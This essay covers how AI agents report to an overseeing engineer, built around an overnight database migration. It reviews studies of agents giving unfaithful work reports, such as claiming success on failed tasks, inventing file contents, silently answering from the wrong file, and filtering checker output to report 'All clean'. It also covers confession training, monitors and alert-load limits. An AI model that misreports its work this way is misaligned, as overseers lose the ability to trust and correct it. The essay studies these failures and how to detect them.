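A "likely" warning is well worth the engineer's five minutes, while the benefit of a "possible" one only roughly matches the time it takes. The agent can send "likely" warnings to her phone and list "possible" ones for her next break. If she ignores the list, she misses the same 19 dangers as she would with the higher threshold.

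The grade should reflect urgency and potential harm as well as likelihood. Deep Space 1's tones indicated how soon people had to respond. An agent should wake the engineer if there is a 4% chance that it is about to delete the only copy of the customer records.

In its advice for GPT-6, OpenAI tells agents not to add unrequested warnings about hypothetical risks. This would remove a lot of empty hedging, but a company using the instruction should make clear that it doesn't cover risks the agent has found evidence of.

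### One message, three reports

Suppose the agent sends the engineer this message at 1 a.m.:

1. Great progress so far tonight!
2. Connected to the old server and the new server.
3. Read the settings file.
4. Lost the connection at 11:52, restored it at 11:53.
5. Copied tables 1 to 31 of 48.
6. Row counts match for tables 1 to 31.
7. Full comparison of contents not done yet.
8. Updated the working notes.
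9. New disk is 82% full (70% at midnight).
10. Found 52,000 cancelled orders, not sure whether to copy them.
11. Copying should end at 3:30.
12. Now copying table 32. More soon!

Every line is true, but the most important one is the ninth. The disk is filling at 12 percentage points an hour, so it will be full at 2:30, an hour before the copying ends. The engineer would have to work this out herself from two numbers in the middle of a list.

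The agent should send an urgent warning to her phone:

> The new server's disk will be full at about 2:30 a.m., an hour before the copying ends. Please add 100 GB before 2:00.
>
> Usage rose from 70% to 82% in the past hour, and the estimate assumes that it keeps rising at that rate. Without more space, the agent will stop copying when the disk is 95% full, at about 2:05, and the shop will open on the old server.
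>
> Link: how to add space

A checkpoint report can go into the conversation at the same time, without another notification:

> The copying needs more disk space to finish. See the warning sent to your phone at 1:00.
>
> Please decide by 3:00 whether to copy 52,000 cancelled orders. Without an answer, the agent will copy them, because you can delete them later.
>
> With enough space, the copying will end at 3:30. Row counts match so far, but nobody has compared the contents. The agent will do that before the switch.
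>
> Links: row counts, log

Suppose the warning wakes her, and she adds the space and goes back to sleep without opening the conversation. In the morning she finds the final report:

> The shop has run on the new server since 5:30 a.m. A full comparison found no differences in any of the 48 tables.
>
> Please try one refund before staff start issuing them at nine. The tests of the refund program didn't run, because the new server doesn't have the testing software. All other tests passed.
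>
> The new database includes the 52,000 cancelled orders, because the agent had no answer to its question about them. The old database is still available, and the agent won't delete it without your approval.
>
> Links: comparison, test results, log

Each report omits different lines of the original:

| Original line | Where it appears | Why the agent leaves it out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Great progress | Nowhere | It contains no facts and conflicts with line 9 |
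| 2. Connected to the servers | Nowhere | The agent couldn't have copied anything otherwise |
| 3. Read the settings | Nowhere | It is a routine step with no surprising result |
| 4. Lost connection | Nowhere | One brief break did no known harm, though repeated breaks would be worth reporting |
| 5. Tables copied | Nowhere | The expected finish time is more useful at 1 a.m., and by morning the agent has copied all 48 |
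| 6. Row counts | Checkpoint | They don't help with the disk, and the full comparison later replaces them |
| 7. No full comparison yet | Checkpoint | It isn't urgent at 1 a.m., and is no longer true by morning |
| 8. Working notes | Nowhere | Only the agent uses them |
| 9. Disk space | Warning, and briefly in the checkpoint | By morning the engineer has solved the problem herself |
| 10. Cancelled orders | Checkpoint and final report | The question can wait until 3:00 and has a safe default, so it shouldn't wake her |
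| 11. Finish time | Warning and checkpoint | By morning the copying is over |
| 12. Copying table 32 | Nowhere | She would assume that table 32 follows table 31 |

The log still contains every omitted fact, so she can look up the lost connection if she later finds a gap in the data.

### When shorter is worse

An agent might well cut the sentences about the refund program, since the final report would be shorter and everything left in it would still be true. Under one of the sample instructions for programming agents in the GPT-5.1 guide, the agent should not mention attempts to run tests, or missing tools for checking the code, unless the user asks or the problem blocks the change. The missing testing software didn't block the switch, so an agent following that instruction would leave it out unless the user asked.

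Under the same instruction, the agent shouldn't mention checks that pass without incident. If the engineer reads nothing about the refund tests, she can't tell whether they passed or never ran. She would probably assume they passed. If they never ran, the refund program would first be tried when staff used it on a real customer.

The missing sentences take her a few seconds to read, and trying a refund takes perhaps five minutes. If the program has a 10% chance of being broken, and finding out before nine saves staff four hours of corrections, the test saves an expected 24 minutes.

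The instruction is more reasonable for a small change to a program, where a developer may run the tests anyway. OpenAI also reduces the risk elsewhere in the guide by telling the agent to explain any check it promised but didn't do. In its later advice for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns against shortening an answer so much that it loses required evidence or completion checks. For GPT-5.5, it asks a programming agent that can't run its checks to explain why and describe the next best check. An agent can safely leave out the checks that passed if it always reports the ones that failed or didn't run.

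## Can the agent be trusted to choose what matters?

An agent that always reports skipped checks protects the engineer only if it knows which checks it skipped and describes them correctly. When it cuts twelve lines to a few sentences, she can't tell from those sentences whether it left out something she needed. More filtering gives her less to read, but it also makes her understanding of the run depend more on the agent's judgement and honesty.

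### Four ways to leave out a problem

Suppose the copy of the shop's database has lost 3,000 customers and the final report doesn't mention it. Any of four failures could be the reason:

| Failure | What happened in the database run |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't notice the problem | It compared the old database with itself |
| It notices the problem but underrates it | It saw the lower count and assumed the missing customers were duplicates |
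| It describes its work wrongly | It reported "All 48 tables match" after comparing 31 |
| It leaves out what reflects badly on it | It deleted the customers by mistake and reported only that the copying was complete |

These failures need different remedies. For example, a better rule about what is important won't help if the agent hasn't noticed the problem. An agent could also leave out embarrassing facts without intending to deceive, because its training rewarded reports that look successful.

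*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that didn't notice a bug in its own fix. A user had reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The code discarded every block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block began with one. The agent discovered this only after the user complained.

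Underrating is the hardest of the four to study, because a researcher has to know what the agent noticed and how important the agent thought it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, includes a suggestive case. One builder reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations worked, although it had received feedback one round earlier that none of the citations matched. We can't tell from the record whether the builder misread the feedback, dismissed it or left it out of its report.

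The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw was a mismatch between the actions an agent listed and the actions it took. In one case, an agent planning a trip listed July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed that it had selected July 9.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents report their own failures. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents couldn't complete as asked, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or irrelevant. When the agents couldn't open the file they needed, GPT-4.1 did best, failing to report the problem in 27.5% of runs. Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5%. In another task, the researchers put a readable file with a similar name next to the unreadable one. In 90% of runs, GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch. Some agents invented the contents of a file they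 couldn't download and saved them as if the download had worked.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition covers any report that makes the run look more successful than it was. Many of the tasks also required answers in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice option, and strict formats made concealment more common. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

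### How often are reports wrong?

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and 100 of those contained more than one. Their published detection scores imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported.

These figures include claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true, and a miscount of to-do items counts the same as a false report that a fix is live. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the results may differ for private company work.

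Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of cases, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. Many of these reports described real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the old version. The engineer could similarly misinterpret "all tests passed" if she didn't ask which database the agent had tested.

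*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents claimed success in 45–48% of the airline and retail tasks they failed. Such false claims occurred in 6% of all conversations, including telecoms, because agents completed most of the tasks. The share of failures that agents claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model that reasons at length before it answers. That model often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

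In the telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the result, for example by seeing whether a phone worked. This may have discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only area where the customer could check, and its tasks differed from the others in other ways.

The trend over time is less clear. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real programming sessions for problems that developers had objected to. Inaccurate self-reports featured in 23% of these problems, and that share rose over 15 months. But problems became less common overall, and the rise wasn't statistically significant when agents in code editors and agents on the command line were analyzed separately. Agents corrected themselves without being asked in only 3% of the cases with a visible resolution. This probably understates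 self-correction, because the study wouldn't have included mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports by agent builders claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few cases the true error rate for admissions could still be above 10%. An engineer with only ten minutes for checking should probably still use them to check work the agent reports as finished.

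### What does silence mean?

When a report doesn't mention damaged records, the engineer has to decide what that means. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know the quality of their goods. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news if they know the seller has the facts.

Suppose the engineer knows that the agent has counted the damaged records. The count is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200 or 300. The agent can withhold the count but can't give a false one, and it does whatever makes her estimate of the count lowest.

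1. If every agent stayed silent, she would estimate the average, 150. An agent that had counted 0 or 100 would do better by reporting its count.
2. Silence then leaves only 200 and 300, so she would estimate 250. An agent that had counted 200 would now report it too.
3. Only an agent that had counted 300 is left, so she should read silence as 300.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the "unraveling" argument as it applies to companies. The company with the best news reveals it, which makes silence look worse, so the company with the next-best news reveals its news too.

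In 1985 Ronald Dye changed one assumption by allowing for a sender who may know nothing. Suppose the agent counts the damaged records in only half of its runs. In eight typical runs, it makes no count in four, and counts 0, 100, 200 and 300 once each. It reports the 0 and the 100, which leaves six silent runs. The four without a count average 150 damaged records, so the engineer's best estimate after silence is

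(4 × 150 + 200 + 300) / 6 = 183

An agent that has counted 200 or 300 now does better by staying silent, because the engineer will then estimate 183. One in three silent agents is withholding a bad count, and she can't tell which. Even if the agent counted in 90% of runs, she would estimate only 254 when it withheld a count of 300.

An AI agent's silence is usually closer to Dye's case, because agents often haven't checked or have checked the wrong thing. The unraveling argument also weakens when disclosure has a downside for the sender. An engineer who tells the agent to send only important messages gives it a reason to omit small problems, so she can infer less from its silence. In both models, the sender can't lie, but agents often make false claims without meaning to, so a favourable report also needs supporting evidence.

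The engineer can learn more from an omission if ordinary software runs the count and gives the agent the result. She then knows that the agent has the number, so a report without it should worry her. Having the software send her the count directly is even simpler.

She may also learn afterwards that the agent withheld something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors discover bad news for themselves. If managers then release figures showing that the news is less bad than investors feared, they had probably been withholding those figures. Similarly, if a customer complains about a missing account and the agent immediately replies that only 200 accounts are missing, she can check the log to see whether it counted them before or after the complaint.

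### Training models to confess

The agent in Dye's case stays silent because a bad count makes it look worse. OpenAI has tried to remove that penalty by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its faults. It published the method in December 2025, and Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain how it works:

1. The model does a task as usual.
2. It then writes a second report, the confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties.
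3. A separate AI judge scores the confession for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the original task.

The researchers used this extra training 25% of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is usually easier than maintaining a lie. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it, so cheating gets more reward on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. A model that cheated can make this likely by pointing to the cheating.

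A test of this idea used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures. But the model's confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100% accuracy, even though the same weak judge scored them.

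Outside that experiment, the model didn't always confess. In 11 of 12 evaluations, it admitted its misbehaviour at least half of the time, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. Five tests looked for invented facts:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented something | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| The model invented nothing | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93% of its inventions. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, so the true figure could be as low as 84%. Quartz gives a failure rate of 4.4% across the tests and describes it as a share of the cases in which the model broke the rules. The same failures would be a much smaller share of all cases. In the table, for example, unconfessed inventions are about 7% of the answers with inventions but 2.9% of all answers.

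False confessions are a bigger problem for an overseer. In these tests, which were designed to provoke inventions, 78% of confessions were true. If the model behaved the same way in ordinary work but invented something in only 5% of answers, about 19% of its confessions would be true, and the engineer would have good reason to stop reading them.

Confessions are a poor way to find problems the agent doesn't notice. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to miss a fault when it was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. They also expect it to answer the questions it is asked, but perhaps not to volunteer information nobody thought to ask for. Some confessions mentioned the bad behaviour without counting it as a failure, which resembles underrating a problem. Training made the model more likely to admit that the behaviour had caused a failure.

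ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away a model's faults could favour models that hide their faults better. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative in which a small add-on to the model does the honest reporting. Software switches the add-on off while the model does its main work, so training the add-on can't change how the model does that work.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the agent's choice

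A confession is still the agent's own account. The engineer can also limit what the agent gets to choose, or have someone else check its choices.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it takes from the engineer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories the agent must always report | Problems it would have underrated or left out | Less than a minute per report | Problems it didn't notice, and false entries |
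| A log the agent can't edit | Descriptions that don't match its actions | Nothing until she opens it, then possibly hours | Effects that the log didn't record |
| Random review of unreported work | All four failures | A few minutes per item | Most rare problems |
| A check or summary by a separate system | False claims, and omissions if it searches the whole log | Time to look into each flag | Mistakes that both systems make |
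| Reports on a clock | Problems that the agent would have held back until the end | A few minutes per report | Whatever the agent leaves out of each report |

Compulsory categories work best as a form. The engineer can require a line for every kind of event she always wants to hear about, such as irreversible steps and skipped checks. On each line, the agent has to write what happened, "none" or "not checked". The last option separates an agent that found nothing from one that never looked, a difference that silence hides in Dye's case. The form also needs space to report a failure, given what Guo and colleagues found about strict formats. They also tried discouraging concealment through the prompt, but this helped only a little. Where software can recognise an event, it should fill in the line itself. The disadvantage is that "none" will usually be true, so the engineer may stop reading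 the form.

The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change it. The log has to record the actions themselves, because a log of the agent's descriptions would have repeated the July 4 error. Even an accurate log can be incomplete. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered the output of a checking program until only a summary line remained, then reported "All clean". The log correctly recorded that line, which showed only that the check had run. Yang and colleagues tried to classify 395 disputed claims but had to leave 56 unresolved because the records didn't establish the facts.

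Random review can find problems that the agent didn't notice, because the agent doesn't choose what the reviewer sees. Software should pick the sample after the work is finished. But a small sample misses most rare faults. If three of the 48 tables are damaged, a random check of five has a 29% chance of including a damaged one, and checking 12 raises this to 59%. The engineer can learn more by reviewing a few items from every run and keeping count. If 29 randomly chosen items in a row have no unreported problem, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten items have one. This assumes that she recognises a problem when she sees it.

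The evidence on separate checking systems is mixed. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work, using their list of common errors. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The detector raised a little more than one flag per report, few enough for an overseer to manage for one agent. But the researchers measured its accuracy against their own labels, which may share some of its errors.

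Advani's results were much worse. When he asked AI models whether customer-service agents had succeeded, even the best did only a little better than guessing, because confident closing messages misled them. The best AI judge found 13% of the false claims of success when it could send 10% of conversations for human review. A simple program trained on past examples found 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms. Yang and colleagues used a newer model and checked each claim separately, which may explain their better results. But the two studies also used different tasks, so we can't tell which change helped.

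Checking claims also misses problems that the report never mentions. The detector could approve every sentence of a report that omits the 3,000 missing customers. A separate system that writes its own summary from the log might include them, but the engineer would then depend on that system's choice of what matters. With both summaries she could look for differences, though she would have more to read.

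An agent that reports on a fixed schedule doesn't choose when to report, but it still chooses what to include. It can leave the missing customers out of an hourly report as easily as out of the final one, unless software adds the customer counts to each report.

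## How much reporting can one person handle across many agents?

When the engineer rehearsed the database move, one agent sent her six reports in six hours. At three minutes each, they took her 18 minutes to read. Suppose she now oversees twenty agents, each moving a different shop's database. They send 120 reports in the same six hours, and reading them takes all six. Each agent follows a sensible reporting rule, but nobody set the rule with the other nineteen agents in mind.

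When one person oversees twenty agents instead of one, each message takes her time to read and also delays whatever is waiting behind it, so c in the value-of-information test is higher and fewer messages pass. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that when coding agents ask for approval of routine actions, they use up the attention that a dangerous action needs, so oversight is safest when an agent asks about only some of its actions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues that compared reviewing everything with reviewing only the cases an automated monitor had flagged. The targeted reviews caught about 15% more misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. But the agents in the experiment misbehaved covertly, and ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to flag.

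### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on the interaction effort, which is roughly how long each contact takes:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

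If an agent can work alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of the engineer's time, fan-out (the number of agents she can oversee at once) is 60 / 5, or 12. Twenty agents would need 100 minutes of her attention every hour.

The engineer can raise fan-out by leaving agents alone for longer or by making each contact shorter, but a gain in one can be lost in the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than it saves. If the engineer doubled the neglect time to 110 minutes by writing more detailed instructions, but each contact then took 12 minutes, fan-out would fall to about 10. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, usually without improving the work.

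*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for other robots or other work. In an earlier experiment by Crandall, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. They completed many more problems when the robot did more of the steering, but the experiment had very few participants.

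Interaction effort is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the other quantities in the formula and calculate interaction effort from them. Suppose the engineer has twenty agents, but on average only six are making progress, and each can work alone for 55 minutes. The formula gives an interaction effort of 11 minutes. If she spends only five minutes reading and typing, she probably spends the other six minutes remembering what that agent was doing.

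### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, each agent needs attention just as the engineer finishes with the one before. Real agents don't take turns, so some wait while she is busy, and at other times she has nothing to do. Queueing theory gives the average effect if neglect times and contact times vary randomly around 55 and five minutes (with exponential distributions) and a waiting agent does nothing:

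| Agents | Share of her time spent on contacts | Average wait for her attention | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62% | 5 minutes | 6.8 |
| 12 | 84% | 11 minutes | 9.3 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 40 minutes | 10.9 |

Going from 12 agents to 20 adds fewer than two working agents and more than triples the wait for an answer to every question. An agent loses less working time if it can continue with other tasks while it waits. But an approval given after 40 minutes may no longer fit the situation, so Jarmak wants the software to reject stale approvals. It should also be clear whether a pending question stops one action, one agent or all agents, since a single ambiguous case could otherwise hold up 19 unrelated jobs.

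Switching between agents takes time too. If the engineer needs three minutes to recall which shop she is looking at and what its agent has done, each contact takes eight minutes and fan-out drops from 12 to just under eight. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, because people can keep only a few of them in mind at once.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual formula ignores false alarms. One five-minute false alarm per agent per hour would double the attention each agent needs and halve fan-out to six. False alarms also increase with the number of agents. If each of twenty agents raises five a day, handling them would take the engineer more than eight hours a day.

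Several agents can also fail together. If twelve stop at once for unrelated reasons, the last one waits 55 minutes before she starts on it. If they all stopped because a shared server failed, one repair may restart all twelve, but she has to recognise that the failures have the same cause.

A machine can also look effective while doing the wrong thing. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, the agent that swapped days and months in the delivery dates had a neglect time of three hours when measured by its copying speed, but it stopped doing useful work when the error began.

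### Limits from control rooms

Oil refineries and chemical plants have had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. Two well-known guides are EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2. Emerson, which sells industrial control systems, publishes typical targets based on EEMUA's:

| Alarms per operator | Target | Action needed above |
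|---|---|---|
| Per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| Per hour | Under 12 | 18 |
| Per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | 5% |

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of a flood that begins when alarms exceed ten in ten minutes and ends when they drop below five in ten minutes. The separate limit on floods is necessary because they can be missed in an average. An operator who gets 96 alarms in one hour and none in the next seven has averaged 12 an hour.

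According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these targets are based largely on the practical experience of companies that helped write the guides, so they aren't measured limits of human attention. They are also hard to meet. Only about a third of the 37 operator consoles studied by Reising and Montgomery (2005) met EEMUA's recommendation of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation.

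The engineer's twenty agents send 20 reports an hour, which is above the level at which a plant should act. Even 12 an hour would take up the whole hour if each needed a five-minute decision. It is better to base the limit on the time she has. If she can spend two hours a day on oversight, she can make 24 five-minute decisions, or about one per agent.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example of an alarm flood. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators struggled for about five hours to bring it under control. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every five seconds per operator. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to find the fault, but the display would still have misled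 them.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated the explosion. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. For an engineer with many agents, that time has to include how long a message waits to be read. If a message usually waits 40 minutes and adding disk space takes ten, a warning sent half an hour before the disk fills is too late unless it can move ahead of other messages.

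### When Google wakes an engineer

Google's site reliability engineers take turns being on call to respond to urgent alerts about its online services. Google's *Being On-Call* limits each engineer to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause of an incident, repairing the damage and writing a review takes six hours on average.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* has four rules for a page:

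- The engineer should be able to react with urgency, which people can do only a few times a day.
- There should be something she can do about the problem.
- The response should require thought, since software can handle anything that doesn't.
- The problem should be new.

Anyone writing an alert should also ask whether the response could wait until morning and whether someone else is getting a page for the same problem.

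These rules come partly from experience with Bigtable, Google's large-scale database. Its slowest requests set off so many alerts that the team spent its time sorting them and often missed the few problems that affected users. The team worked on speeding up the slow requests, temporarily lowered the performance target and turned off email alerts. Google says this gave engineers time to fix the underlying problems, but it doesn't report how many real problems the team missed before and after the change.

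Some of the rules fit agents badly. Google prefers to page people about symptoms, such as a website returning errors, and about causes only if they are very definite and imminent. An agent that is about to delete the wrong database produces no symptom until it is too late. The rule that pages should be about new problems doesn't suit approval requests either. The engineer may have approved the same kind of deletion for nineteen shops, but the twentieth shop's copy could still be faulty.

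Jarmak has written rules for waking the person who runs a group of coding agents. The agents should wake that person for suspected wrong decisions and for questions of scope or trust, but not for successful runs or routine maintenance. Each message has to state what is at stake, ask a question that takes one line to answer, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide. Jarmak's test of success is that "engineers should not learn to ignore the messages".

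That is a good test of what the agents send, but an agent that almost never sends anything would also pass. Jarmak reports using the rules but has not measured how much time they save, how deeply people review, or how many defects get through.

### Sending fewer messages

Suppose the backup server that all twenty agents use loses its network connection. Each agent reports a failed connection, a failed test, a paused copy and a later finish time. The engineer gets 80 messages about one fault.

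Merging duplicates would reduce the 20 connection failures to one message. Google recommends getting close to one alert per incident. But perhaps the network caused only 19 of the failures, and the agent for the fourteenth shop had an expired password. The merged message would hide this, and the engineer might think she had finished when the network returned. The software should list the agents it has grouped together and send a new message about any that still can't connect after the repair. Engineers can also wrongly group problems themselves. Google warns that after three pages with the same outside cause, an engineer is tempted to assume the fourth has it too.

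The software could also suppress reports of the fault's known consequences, such as the paused copies and failed tests. Google has had only limited success with complicated rules of this kind, because its systems keep changing. It uses simple rules for stable arrangements. For example, engineers get no alerts about slow responses from a data centre after they have moved its traffic elsewhere. An agent's work changes much more from one day to the next. If one shop's tests fail at 2:20 because of swapped dates, a rule that treats every failed test as a result of the network fault will hide the error. The software should stop suppressing reports when the network returns, and the agents should then repeat the tests.

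Ranking keeps every message in the list and puts the most important first. If 40 messages arrive each day and the engineer can answer 24, the lowest 16 wait, and the next day's urgent messages go in above them. A minor question could wait for weeks, so its rank should rise as its deadline approaches. The agents shouldn't rank their own messages, because an agent that marked everything urgent would get the quickest answers. One rule for all twenty agents would be fairer, and the engineer could check it for mistakes by reading a few random messages from the bottom of the list.

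A digest is a batch of messages condensed into one report. In Jarmak's system, mechanical work continues overnight, while decisions that need a person go into a structured record for the morning. But a question may become urgent after the agent has filed it, so the software has to take it out of the digest if its deadline moves earlier. Summaries can also hide uneven progress. "Copying is 95% complete across all shops" may mean that every shop is nearly finished, or that nineteen are finished and one hasn't started.

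### Testing a reporting policy

An obvious measure is the share of messages that led the engineer to do something. It is easy to calculate if she records each decision, but it says nothing about events that no agent reported. Suppose 200 important events occur in a month, and the company compares two policies:

| | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 50 | 400 |
| Messages that led to action | 40 | 160 |
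| Share that led to action | 80% | 40% |
| Important events missed | 160 | 40 |

The strict policy scores twice as high on the first measure but misses four times as many events. If each message takes five minutes and each event she catches saves 120 minutes, the strict policy saves 4,550 minutes in the month and the looser one saves 17,200. The looser policy keeps this advantage only if she keeps responding. Its 40% is barely above the level at which people still responded quickly in Getty and colleagues' experiment. Measuring only missed events would be just as misleading, because agents that reported every step would miss none.

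To find missed events, a reviewer has to read parts of the logs that led to no message, which also guards against agents that leave things out. Jarmak recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and unflagged cases to estimate misses. The unflagged sample should include more of the kinds of work where misses are most likely, and the reviewer then has to adjust the estimate for that oversampling.

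Suppose the strict policy leaves 10,000 steps unreported, of which 2,000 changed data and 8,000 only read it. The engineer reviews 150 of the changes and finds 12 important events, or 8%. She finds none in 50 of the read-only steps. Her estimate is 8% of 2,000, or 160 missed events. If she forgot to adjust for having reviewed a larger share of the changes, and applied the overall rate of 12 in 200 to all 10,000 steps, she would get 600. Even the adjusted estimate is rough, because finding nothing in 50 read-only steps is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, which would add more than 400 missed events.

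The company should also measure the time from an event to the moment the engineer learns of it. The log shows when the event happened, when the agent sent its message and when she opened it. If most of the delay comes before the message, the agent was slow to notice or report the problem. If most of it comes after, she probably has too many messages or the agent chose the wrong channel. Averages are a poor guide here as well, because they can hide a long delay on the only warning that mattered. If she opens 99 warnings within two minutes and one after eight hours, the average is under seven minutes.

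Important warnings may be too rare to show whether she would respond to the next one, but the company can mix in harmless test warnings, like the disabled request to delete the live database. The tests have to look like real warnings and arrive at both busy and quiet times. A few successes don't establish much, because an engineer who misses one warning in five still has an 11% chance of catching ten tests in a row. But every test takes some of her attention, and too many would teach her that warnings are usually fake.

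A test warning shows whether a message reaches the engineer and whether she responds, but not whether an agent would have sent it. To test all three, the company can damage a few records in a practice database and see whether the agent notices and reports the damage, and whether the engineer acts on the report. Google runs drills in which engineers deal with staged failures, partly because people who are rarely on call become less familiar with the systems they look after.

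The company can use these measures to find out how many agents she can oversee. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until performance stops improving. She could start with four agents and add two at a time, as long as missed events and delays don't rise. The company should judge performance by the number of databases moved correctly, not by how many agents are busy.
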